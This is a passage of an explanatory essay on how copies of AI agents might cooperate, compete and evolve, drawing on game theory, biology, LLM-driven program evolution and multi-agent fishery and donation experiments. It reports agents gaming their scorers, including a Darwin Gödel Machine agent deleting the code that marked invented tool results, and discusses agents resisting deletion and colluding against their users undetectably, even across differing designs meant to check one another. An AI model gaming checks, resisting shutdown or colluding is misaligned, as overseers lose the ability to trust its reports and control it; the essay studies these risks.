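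Shulman also thinks copies could enforce agreements between rival lineages. Two hostile states could form inspection teams with members from each side, then regularly restore the inspectors to an earlier saved version so that they took no secrets home. This would make Bostrom's singleton easier to build, whether its values were good or bad. A state made up of superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war, since it could treat the loss of 90 per cent of its members as routine and replace them later.

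Shulman's January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extended the argument to intelligent programs in general. But willingness to be deleted is an advantage only over rivals who object to it. Companies already start AI agents for single tasks and end them afterwards, usually without resistance, so this willingness doesn't give any model much of an edge over another. It would start to matter if some agents learned to resist.

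Hanson accepts that copies of one highly trained worker would coordinate somewhat better, but doubts that this leads to superorganisms. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that ordinary contracts could achieve most of the same gains. For example, before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy would end when it could no longer pay for its computer. Lineages would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from one another, and extending those rights to dealings between copies would cost little.

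Hanson also points out that keeping copies alike has disadvantages. Copies that adapt to different jobs may have no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A lineage that keeps restarting from a single generalist may lose each job to a specialist.

### What copies do not share

Two copies can have word-for-word the same goal and still be opponents. If each wants to maximise the profits of "the account I manage", and they manage competing accounts, one copy's gain is the other's loss. They have the same interests only if the goal refers to the same outcome regardless of which copy holds it, such as the combined profits of both accounts. Similarly, a reader commenting on Hanson's essay argues that emulations that all put the individual first would share a value and still not form a superorganism.

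Shulman has a partial answer. Suppose an emulation cares about its own future copies but not about its siblings, the other copies of its original. If it makes two copies and cares about both equally, it would prefer them to care about each other, so it has a reason to edit them to do so. Even a self-centred agent might therefore produce unselfish copies if it can change their goals.

Copies also become less alike as their memories and contexts diverge, or if they receive further training. Mutation has a similar effect on the cells of a body. Howe and colleagues explain that relatedness depends on the gene that affects the behaviour, so a cell with a new selfish mutation has a relatedness of zero to its neighbours at that gene, even if the rest of its genes are identical. Such mutations can lead to cancer. By analogy, two agents with the same weights may cooperate poorly if a single line in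 one agent's instructions tells it to win at the other's expense.

Most animals limit the problem by starting each generation from a single cell. Selfish mutations outside the egg and sperm cells die with the body. If a new body grows from a selfish cell, all its cells are selfish, so it competes poorly with other bodies. Restarting agents from saved weights has the same effect, and Shulman proposes it for this purpose. The agents then lose whatever they learned, unless someone saves it elsewhere.

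Drift can also survive a restart if it is saved outside the agent. Most cancers have too little time to evolve complex adaptations, but a few in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams pass from animal to animal, and these show adaptations for avoiding their hosts' defences. An agent can similarly pass on its drift by writing notes to a memory that later copies read, or by producing output that becomes training data for the next model.

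### Playing against yourself

The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is a standard test of cooperation. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and they never meet again. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

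Some philosophers think two copies should cooperate anyway. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the argument to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. Two players who reason identically will make the same choice, the argument goes, so they will get either 3 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting, and both should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality".

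The argument for cooperating weakens as copies diverge. If the other player makes the same choice as you with probability p, you can expect 3p points when you cooperate and 4 − 3p when you defect, so cooperation looks better only if p is above two-thirds. Many decision theorists reject this calculation even when p is 1, arguing that your choice does not cause the other player's, so you should defect and gain the extra point. The payoffs alone do not determine which view is right. In practice, an AI agent's training may determine which one it acts on.

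### Programs that read each other

Letting players read each other's code avoids this dispute. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) has each player submit a program that can read the other's program before it chooses. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The programs match, so each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither can gain by switching. The players don't need to trust each other or expect to meet again.

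This makes cooperation possible but not inevitable. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither player gains by changing only their own program. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any achievable result in which each player gets at least what they could secure if the others tried to minimize their score. In this game that minimum is 1 point. One player could therefore always cooperate while the other cooperates only half the time, for average scores of 1.5 and 3.5. Identical programs can produce this unequal result if each acts according to its player number. Copies that agree to cooperate may therefore still have to bargain over who gets the better role.

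A test for identical code is also fragile. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch notes that adding a comment to one program, which doesn't change how it runs, is enough to make the other defect. Barasz and colleagues warn that a population of such programs would resemble a war between incompatible cliques.

They propose a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Let S be the sentence "both programs cooperate". If S has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. Anyone can verify this from the code, and so can the formal system of arithmetic in which FairBot looks for proofs. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, then applies:

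if ⊢ (□S → S), then ⊢ S

The symbol ⊢ means "the system proves", and □S means "S has a proof in the system". Because the system proves that S is true if S is provable, the system also proves S itself. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate. As long as the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages, since only their behaviour matters. FairBot cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, though it could get 4 points instead of 3 by defecting. A variant called PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators and gets the extra point.

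FairBot's search for a proof could go on forever, but Critch showed that versions with a limit on proof length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI safety* that finding how high it must be is an open problem, although mathematicians have now checked proof-based cooperation by computer.

Programs can also simulate each other instead of proving things about each other. Caspar Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a program that cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the result. The chance of cooperating without running the opponent keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. If ε is 5 per cent, the chain ends after 20 runs on average, and an opponent that always defects gets 1.15 points, compared with 3 for cooperating.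 Oesterheld shows that these programs also cooperate with proof-based ones. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, adds that simulation treats programs the same way if they behave the same way.

The proof-based versions fit AI agents poorly, because nobody can yet prove much about what a large neural network will do. Simulation is more realistic, since a copy could run another copy to see how it responds. But an agent's behaviour depends on its instructions and memory as well as its weights, so the simulating copy would need to see those too, and a company may want to keep them private. Barasz and colleagues stress that perfectly reliable exchange of code is artificial, and that their theorems show only what is possible.

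Cooperation between agents may also harm everyone else. Levine warns that agents able to read one another could collude against the people they work for, in ways people could neither match nor detect.

### Imitating a member of the group

Agents that cannot read each other's code might rely on a signal instead. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, Robson (1990) considers a mutant with a "secret handshake" in a population that always defects. The mutant cooperates with anyone who gives the signal and defects against everyone else. With the payoffs above, ordinary defectors get 1 point per meeting. Mutants also get 1 from ordinary defectors but 3 from each other, so they spread.

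Then a cheat appears that gives the signal and defects. Against an honest signaller, it gets 4 points, while another honest signaller would get 3. Against another cheat, it gets 1 point, while an honest signaller would get 0. Because cheats score one point more in either case, they take over and the signal becomes worthless. Robson concludes that a handshake can make cooperation succeed in the one-shot game temporarily but not permanently.

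A new handshake can start the process again. *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Wiseman and Yilankaya, 1999) found that populations cycle between cooperation and defection. In its model, cooperation occurs half the time on average as mutations become extremely rare. The later journal version makes the weaker claim that cooperation occurs a positive fraction of the time.

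Biologists call the same difficulty the green-beard problem. A green-beard gene would give its carriers a visible label and make them recognise and help anyone else who has it. Carriers need not be relatives in the ordinary sense. A "falsebeard" that has the label but gives no help can destroy this cooperation.

Such genes can survive if the label is hard to separate from the help. Wu and Han (2026), in *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast*, studied a gene that makes yeast cells stick together in clumps, which protects them from acid. Some cells without the gene got into the clumps and benefited without bearing the burden of helping. But cells with the gene stuck mainly to one another. In a mixture that started with equal shares of both types, they made up over 80 per cent of the clumps after 36 hours. When cells without the gene started at about 1 per cent of the mixture, their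 share fell under acid stress.

AI agents could have both kinds of label. A name or writing style is easy to fake. A secret phrase in a model's weights is harder to guess, but anyone who obtains the weights can create a falsebeard by retraining the model to pursue another goal while it still knows the phrase. Comparing the agents' complete programs, including instructions and memory as well as weights, would expose the falsebeard. A company could also keep a register of the copies it runs, which would make the agents' trust in one another depend on that company.

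### Why a common host is a good target

A parasite that can infect the most common type of host finds new hosts most easily. *Coinfecting parasites can modify fluctuating selection dynamics in host–parasite coevolution* describes how such a parasite can spread and harm the common hosts, while rare hosts that resist it become more common. Parasites that infect the new majority then gain the advantage. As in the RNA droplets, this cycle preserves diversity only if the hosts already differ.

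The biologist J. B. S. Haldane argued that a rare host escapes disease "just because of its rarity". *Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection Is Frequently Confounding* counters that a host with an effective defence might do just as well if it were common. Similarly, if customers leave a vulnerable AI model for a secure one, they may replace one monoculture with another. Diversity lasts only if attackers follow the customers and the new favourite becomes vulnerable too.

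Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and a newly discovered attack has a 10 per cent chance of working against any given design. If all the agents share one design, the expected loss is 100 agents, but the actual loss is either 1,000 or nothing. With ten equally common designs whose weaknesses are independent, the expected loss is still 100. This diversity cuts the chance of losing every agent from one in ten to one in ten billion, but raises the chance of losing at least some from 10 to 65 per cent.

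The calculation changes if an attacker can choose a target. Suppose that developing an attack on one design costs as much as 300 captured agents are worth. Attacking the uniform population captures all 1,000 agents, for a profit equal to the value of 700. If the population is split evenly among ten designs, each attack captures only 100 agents and loses money, so a rational attacker would not attack. If one design has 70 per cent of the agents, attacking it is profitable however many other designs there are. If an attack costs only as much as 50 agents are worth, it is profitable to attack all ten equally common designs.

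Diversity helps most when an attack spreads from agent to agent. If each captured agent passes the attack to five others, the attack grows fivefold per round in a uniform population. If there are ten equally common designs and the attack works on only one, an average of 0.5 of those five contacts are vulnerable, so the attack dies out.

Experiments with living hosts support the idea that genetic diversity protects populations from parasites. Gibson and Nguyen (2020) combined 102 studies in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* In experiments, diversity reduced parasitism by about 50 per cent in crops and about 20 per cent in other hosts. Surveys of natural populations showed no consistent relationship, perhaps partly because parasites can themselves make populations more diverse.

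The protection that diversity gives depends on how specialised the parasite is. Paplauskas (2026), in *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*, reanalysed 211 comparisons in animals and bacteria and concluded that diversity seems to protect only against parasites that infect a single species. Likewise, having ten AI designs offers little protection against an attack that works on all of them. The calculations above assumed that weaknesses are independent, but models with similar training data may share them.

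### Patching and deliberate diversity

AI agents have a defence that RNA lacks, because their owners can repair them. When a parasite attacked the RNA in the droplets, resistance had to arise by chance mutation and then spread over many rounds. A company can correct a flaw in all its copies at once, without selection. Uniformity even helps here, since one patch may cover every agent, whereas agents with different designs may each need their own.

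Patching works only if it is faster than the attack. If an attack captures one of 1,000 agents and the number captured doubles every hour, a patch after five hours limits the damage to 32 agents, but after ten hours all 1,000 are lost. A company also cannot patch copies of a public model that other people run, and a faulty patch could disable every agent at once.

Owners can also diversify on purpose. In one study that Gibson and Nguyen cite, farmers who mixed rice varieties halved the damage from a fungal disease and no longer needed fungicide. Gibson and Nguyen suggest that diversity protects crops particularly well partly because breeders know which varieties resist which diseases and can choose the mixture to match. An AI company could similarly test its models against known attacks and combine ones that fail in different ways.

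Whether using several designs is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to lose every agent at once. In the example with an untargeted attack, ten designs did not reduce the expected loss, so an owner who minds losing 1,000 agents ten times as much as losing 100 has no reason to accept weaker or more expensive models. A hospital that can manage with nine-tenths of its agents, but not with none, has a strong reason to accept them. Each customer may still prefer the best single model, and if most choose the same one, the market becomes an unplanned monoculture.

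Mixing designs also makes cooperation harder than it is between copies, since agents that cooperate only with identical code would defect against other designs. But programs like FairBot show that different designs could still cooperate, so an owner who assigns one model to check another cannot rely on the difference between them to prevent collusion.

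## Evolution experiments in which language models write the changes

Researchers were evolving computer programs long before language models could write code, usually by making random changes and keeping the versions that worked best. Since 2022, they have increasingly had a language model write the changes instead. These experiments keep selection but replace blind variation with directed variation, so they come close to isolating one difference between RNA and AI agents.

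Most of these experiments use the same loop. The system picks a parent from a store of programs, a language model rewrites it, an automatic scorer tests the result, and the system stores the new program if it qualifies. High scorers usually become parents more often, so a program's fitness depends on its score.

In nearly all of this work, people write the scorer and control the copying, so these are breeder settings. A program in these settings cannot get copied more by taking over a computer or making a deal with a rival, so the results are weak evidence about how agents would compete if nobody controlled their copying.

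### What a model can change in one step

In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) compared model-written changes with random ones. They added up to five bugs to a short function that reports whether an odd number of its four inputs are 1. Four of the bugs gave variables the wrong names, and the fifth broke the arithmetic. Each attempt had to fix every bug in a single change. Random mutation's success rate fell exponentially as the number of bugs grew, and none of 100,000 tries fixed all five. A language model trained on programmers' edits to code on GitHub did fix all five.

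If a random change has a one-in-100 chance of fixing each bug, its chance of fixing five at once is one in ten billion. Evolution through random changes can avoid such odds only if each repair raises fitness, so that selection keeps it until the next one arises. A language model that has learned what working code looks like can make all five repairs together, even if fixing only some of the bugs would have been useless.

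Lehman and colleagues then used the loop to design simulated walking robots, which the model had not seen in training. Starting from one mediocre hand-written design, the loop produced hundreds of thousands of programs for working robots.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to AI agents. Each agent was a language model plus the code that gave it tools and instructions. The model's weights stayed fixed, so agents differed only in this code. A second model read records of tasks a parent had failed and proposed an improvement, which the parent then wrote into its own code.

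The original agent could run commands and edit whole files. After 80 rounds, each producing one new agent, the best agent solved 50 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, compared with 20 per cent for the original. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The evolved agents could edit part of a file, and they made several attempts at a task before choosing the best. The evolved code also helped a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks with it, compared with 19 per cent with the original code.

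Adaptation in the SWE-bench run was cumulative, because later agents built on features that earlier ones had added. It took only 80 new agents, and the system discarded about half of them because they could no longer edit code. Spiegelman's RNA, by contrast, went through 74 transfers, each involving vast numbers of molecules, and mostly lost parts.

The system keeps every working agent in an archive, and any of them can become a parent unless its score is already perfect. An agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and has n working offspring gets the weight

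w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1 / (1 + n)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has four offspring has a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30 per cent and has no offspring has a weight of 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of the system with parts changed or removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 tasks.

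| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any changes | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Top scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| Original agent writes every change | 39% | 28% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23% | 14% |

When the original agent wrote every change, the loop still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, so self-modification accounts for only 11 of the 30 points. Without the archive, almost all the improvement disappeared. On the Polyglot sample, the full system's lead over the two middle versions is only four or five tasks, though three runs of the full system gave similar results, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

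The archive helped because good agents can have poor ancestors. Two agents in the winning SWE-bench lineage scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have dropped them. Harris's lineage exponent reflects the same idea. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides selection by a measure of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants.

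The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. Because people also chose the benchmarks, Boudry, borrowing a comparison from the AI model Claude, likens the system to a corn breeder and Tierra to a dish of bacteria exposed to antibiotics. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, including Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified.

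### How much selection adds

A language model may be able to write a good solution without evolution, in which case researchers could ask it many times and keep the best answer. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with 600 recorded runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks. For the repeated asking, the same model wrote 8,000 programs for each task without seeing earlier attempts.

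Researchers usually compare the two approaches after equal numbers of programs. But an evolutionary prompt includes the parent and other earlier programs, so each new program uses about six times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Oved and colleagues gave both approaches the same number of tokens and removed programs that cheated. Evolution's best score was then at most 5 per cent higher than the other approach's in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task.

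In the other three, evolution beat independent sampling by 23 to 28 per cent. All three involved the Heilbronn triangle problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle between any three of them is as large as possible. Edits to a good arrangement kept improving it, whereas on the other tasks a fresh attempt was almost as good as an edit. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, while independent sampling had mostly levelled off, so longer runs might widen the gap.

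Directed variation can therefore speed up adaptation partly by reducing the need for selection. When the model can write a good program from scratch, rounds of copying add little. Selection matters more when improvements have to build on one another.

### Programs that fight in Core War

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, programs called warriors compete directly. They share one memory, and each is written to make the others crash. Any warrior can overwrite or execute any part of that memory, so a warrior's success depends on which others are present.

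*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to write and modify warriors. In each round, the system evolved a new warrior to beat the champions of earlier rounds, then added the winner to the opponents for later rounds. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that organisms must keep adapting to keep up with one another.

The researchers first ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 warriors written by people. Collectively, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3 per cent of these opponents, but the average evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent. Each was specialised for the opponent it had evolved against.

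Longer runs produced generalists. Kumar and colleagues started 96 runs from different human-written warriors and tested each round's champion against 317 human-written warriors. On average, champions from later rounds beat or tied with a larger share of the 317. The runs did not select for success against this test set, so facing a changing series of opponents was enough to favour broad ability.

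Champions from separate runs also became more alike in behaviour, measured by how well each did against every warrior in the test set, but their code did not become more alike. The behavioural convergence was weak, visible only across many runs, and at the observed rate would take an exponential number of rounds to complete. Still, it shows why differences in code are an unreliable sign of diversity. Two warriors whose code looks unrelated can lose to the same opponents, and two AI models from different companies might similarly be vulnerable to the same attack.

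Some champions formed rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. These cycles were common when each new warrior had to beat only the latest champion. The number of cycles fell by 77 per cent when each new warrior had to beat up to ten earlier champions. The system kept old champions as permanent opponents, whereas in Tierra old types could die out and leave room for strategies they would have beaten. The old champions never adapted in response to new warriors, so the contest was simpler than one between populations evolving together.

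### Cheating the scorer instead of a neighbour

A parasite in Tierra got copied by using a neighbour's copying routine. Doing this wouldn't help a program in the loop, because the system copies whatever scores well. But a program can still get copied without doing the work people want if it exploits a flaw in the scorer.

Zhang and colleagues saw an agent cheat its scorer when they tried to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they had not used. The scorer used special markers in the agent's records to detect false reports. One agent was told to leave the markers alone but removed the code that wrote them. It got a perfect score of 2 after only two modifications, without solving the problem. The best agent that did not cheat reached 1.67. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and cheating was more frequent when they did not hide it. A model that reads the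 scorer can aim its changes at the scorer's weak points, which random mutation cannot do.

When a program finds a way to cheat, selection spreads it. In one of the tasks that Oved and colleagues studied, programs had to schedule 300 transactions efficiently. The best-scoring program got five times the baseline score by scheduling only three of them. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs were all versions of the same exploit. After the researchers checked that programs had scheduled every transaction, the apparent fivefold advantage of one evolutionary method shrank to 2 per cent.

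Similar failures turn up elsewhere:

- *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) calls such cheating a frequent problem in experiments with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving algorithms. One user found that it had created a new kind of list with a different meaning of "length". A second AI agent checked each experiment's setup for known loopholes, but cheats remained common.
- In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), programs chose which parts of a language model's working memory to keep. The scorer did not check that they stayed within the memory budget, and evolution exploited such gaps twice. The researchers patched the scorer after one case and discarded the winning result in the other.

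These cheats resemble parasites in that they benefit from a process they contribute nothing to, but a parasite's spread is limited by the supply of hosts. Suppose a parasite leaves 3 copies if it finds a host and none otherwise, while hosts always leave 2. If hosts make up a share h of the population and meetings are random, the parasite's fitness is 3h, so its share stops growing once hosts fall to two-thirds of the population. A program that cheats the scorer leaves 3 copies however common it becomes, because any number of programs can exploit the same scorer. It can therefore take over the population completely.

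People can end the cheat's advantage at once by fixing the scorer or barring cheats from becoming parents. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a second agent reads each program's code and excludes any that exploits the scorer. This works only for cheats the second agent recognises. Harris's advice to allocate computing power by objective tests has the same limit, as Harris acknowledges. The scheduling scorer was objective and still rewarded programs that skipped nearly all the work.

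### Whether diversity lasts without protection

In Ray's test with 20 program sizes, a parasite preserved types that faster copiers would otherwise have displaced. Designers of these newer systems usually protect variety directly. Lehman et al. and Kumar et al. both used MAP-Elites, which keeps an archive of programs divided into cells by their behavior. In Core War, the cells depended on how many parallel processes a warrior started and how much memory it used. A new warrior competed only with the one already in its cell, so an excellent warrior of one type could not displace a mediocre one of another.

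The evidence that diversity would fade without separate cells or an archive is mostly indirect. When Kumar and colleagues put all warriors in a single cell, performance fell, especially in later rounds, but they did not measure how much diversity was lost. Zhang and colleagues' version without an archive kept only one agent, so it could not show whether diversity would last.

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a language model change a small program 300 times in a row without selection, accepting every valid result. They counted the distinct structures, ignoring details such as whether a command was to turn left or right. The median series passed through about 10 structures, while random mutation produced about 143 on average. Many series settled into a short loop, such as alternating indefinitely between two programs. Model-written changes may therefore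 be more likely to work than random ones but produce less variety.

The wording of the request made a large difference. Asking for "exploratory modifications" led to 140 structures on average, compared with 1.7 for "a small mutation". Reasoning also helped, and GPT-5 Mini reached up to 225 structures when allowed to reason before answering, more than random mutation usually did. Gurkan and colleagues used one small programming language, and when comparing models they ran each combination of model and request only once. Programs with the same structure can also behave differently. So the narrowness may be a weakness of particular models and prompts that more capable reasoning models largely avoid.

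Populations can still narrow when selection is restored. *Heuristic Search as Language-Guided Program Optimization* (2026) found that one method, ReEvo, kept elaborating a few successful ideas. Forcing the choice of dissimilar parents improved every method tested, and ReEvo the most. But more variety is not always better. In *LEVI* (2026), the archive with the widest variety contained many low-scoring programs, while the full method kept programs that were both varied and good.

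### Blind variation in models that copy themselves

In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, November 2026), the language models were the replicators, and changes came from copying errors. Each tiny model wrote out a program that trained a new model to write out the same program. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first program. Of 60 offspring over three generations, 43 were exact copies. The other 17 contained random errors, and none of them worked. By comparison, about half of the deliberately rewritten agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine worked.

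Hintze then let a population of 100 models evolve from a deliberately poor copier. Each model received the same computing budget and used part of it for its own training and the rest to produce offspring. Hintze drew the next generation at random from these offspring, without scoring the models, so those that needed little computing to train and copied themselves accurately left more descendants. Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent because of two mutations that each happened to delete a line break.

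An earlier version of the experiment chose parents by copying speed alone. One mutant barely trained its model, which made it extremely fast but unable to produce working offspring. It filled 99 of the 100 parent slots, and the population died out in the next generation. Spiegelman's RNA could not fail this way, because the enzyme copied only molecules that still had the sequence it recognised. Zhang and colleagues guarded against the same failure by archiving only agents that could still edit code.

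When selection rewarded both accuracy and low cost, one lineage cut the cost of each copy by a factor of more than 20,000. Like Spiegelman's RNA, it lost parts it did not need for copying.

In another version, models copied their weights directly and introduced random changes while copying. Twelve populations independently evolved to switch these changes off. Most changes were harmful, so models that made perfect copies left more working descendants. Selection had removed the variation it depended on, so these populations could not adapt further unless someone redesigned them.

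## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

In most of the evolution experiments with language models, a scorer determined which programs were copied, and the programs did not interact. Since 2024, researchers have also put groups of language-model agents into situations where simple replicators would overuse a resource or exploit their neighbours. These agents can plan, and in many of the experiments they can talk and keep memories. Few of the experiments include copying, so they are better evidence about whether agents show restraint than about whether selection would preserve it.

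### A shared fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim. Five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-tonne limit. The group can therefore take 50 tonnes a month, or 10 each, indefinitely, but if each agent takes 20 in the first month, no fish remain. A run succeeds if the stock lasts 12 months. Two more scenarios, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

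The researchers tested fifteen models, with five runs per scenario. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 8 of 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4-turbo with 6. Most of the smaller models exhausted the resource within a month or two. Among agents running on the four most successful models, overuse rose by about 22 per cent when the researchers prevented them from talking to each other.

Piatti and colleagues also tried a prompt based on the question "What if everybody does that?", and groups lasted four months longer on average. Besides raising a moral question, the prompt included a warning that stocks would fall if everyone took more than a stated amount, so agents did not have to calculate that limit themselves. Arithmetic may have been much of the problem, since models that could choose a sustainable catch on their own also kept the resource alive longest (R² = 0.92). But stronger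 models are better at many things, so the correlation does not prove that this skill made the difference.

In another test, a newcomer whose only goal was its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months. The success rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In one of the better runs, the newcomer first took a large catch, then cut back after the others discussed it. The hosts in Tierra had no comparable way to change a parasite's behaviour.

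These results are now mainly of historical interest, because later models do better. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery scenario with additional, newer models, including DeepSeek-V3, in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. They found that large models could sustain the fishery with or without the extra prompt, while smaller ones failed without it. In mixed groups, strong models could lead weaker ones to behave more sustainably. However, they ran each repeated set-up only three times, and a model that succeeds half the time has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding in all three runs.

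### When the fishery cannot feed everyone

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) made the fishery harsher and gave agents a way to enforce agreements. Each agent needs seven fish per round and drops out permanently if it cannot cover a shortfall from savings. Agents can write laws as short computer programs, preview their effects and vote on them. The simulation enforces the laws that pass. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and ran each set-up five times per model.

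With plenty of fish and no laws, groups lasted all 12 rounds without any agent starving in 52.5 per cent of runs. Laws raised this to 75 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.21). Laws made little difference when fish were scarce. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity shrank until it could supply only 28 fish per round, enough for exactly four agents. Groups with laws avoided starvation in 1 run out of 40, and groups without laws in none.

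Agents could have saved the rest of the group by removing one member early enough. They often proposed laws to remove members but almost always voted them down. Of the 118 proposals in this version whose previews named the members to be removed, 91 would have removed at least two, and only one of those passed. Letting the models reason at length before acting raised the success rate to 27.5 per cent, and all eleven successful groups removed members. Giving the group 100 units of savings at the start worked equally well, but agents in those groups mostly shared the savings and kept everyone.

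In seven of the eight models, agents were more willing to approve their own proposals when the preview named someone else than when it named the agents themselves. Members of Shulman's superorganisms would not behave this way, because they accept deletion to serve a shared goal. Running on the same model was not enough to give these agents such a goal.

Rehm asked agents to vote on a fixed law that removed them from a group facing fatal scarcity. With no added note, they approved it 34 per cent of the time. A one-sentence note in the prompt about duty to the community raised approval to 91 per cent, while one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 per cent. Approval also depended on the form of the law. Agents passed a removal law 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the victim, and 55 per cent of the time when the removal would happen later to someone the preview did not name. Showing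 them the law's full code did not close the gap.

### Passing strategies to the next generation

None of the fishery experiments let successful agents leave more copies. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, added a form of inheritance to a donor game. In each round, agents meet in pairs, and one can give part of its resources to the other. The recipient gets twice what the donor gives, so everyone gains if everyone donates, but each agent does better by keeping what it has. Agents never meet the same partner twice. Donors see how their partner treated its last recipient, and a little of what happened before that.

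Vallinder and Hughes had 12 language-model agents play 12 rounds of a donation game. The richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own versions. This was repeated for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models. Donations grew in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They showed little lasting increase with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell in all five runs with GPT-4o.

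Part of the difference may come from how generous the agents were at the start. In the three successful Claude runs, first-generation agents gave away an average of 50 to 54 per cent of their resources, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two failed runs. Claude's strategies were also somewhat better at withholding donations from agents that gave little, which helped generous agents survive.

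A third explanation is that generosity changes as strategies pass to new agents, even without selection. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. Some of the change may therefore belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their design cannot rule this out. Repeating the experiment with survivors chosen at random would show how much generosity changes without selection.

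The researchers then let donors give up some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of a recipient's. This helped Claude's groups and hurt Gemini's. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters, destroying resources on both sides, while Claude agents punished in 0.06 per cent. GPT-4o's results hardly changed. The power to punish therefore helps only agents that use it sparingly. The theory of enforcement assumes this restraint, since its inspectors fine only cheats.

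Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied selection on a larger scale. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, instructing them to be either selfish or public-spirited. The models turned these strategies into code, and 512 simulated users each adopted one. In every generation, each user compared its earnings with those of another user chosen at random and might switch to that user's model and attitude. The probability of switching was 50 per cent if both had earned the same and rose to 73 per cent if the other user had earned more by the largest possible margin. The researchers ran each set-up 100 times for 2,000 generations.

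Only 9 to 19 per cent of users remained public-spirited in groups of 64, depending on the game, compared with 18 to 56 per cent in groups of four. Total earnings stayed near the bottom of the possible range in the larger groups and were much higher in the smaller ones. One of the games shows why group size matters. A player who contributes one unit creates two, which the whole group shares equally, so the contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of contributors, who then earn more than users in selfish groups.

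The models' ability to plan did not prevent this outcome. They wrote their strategies once, could not negotiate, and had no control over which strategies users copied. Users copied the strategies that had earned more, so strategies spread as they would under blind selection.

### Selection for low cost

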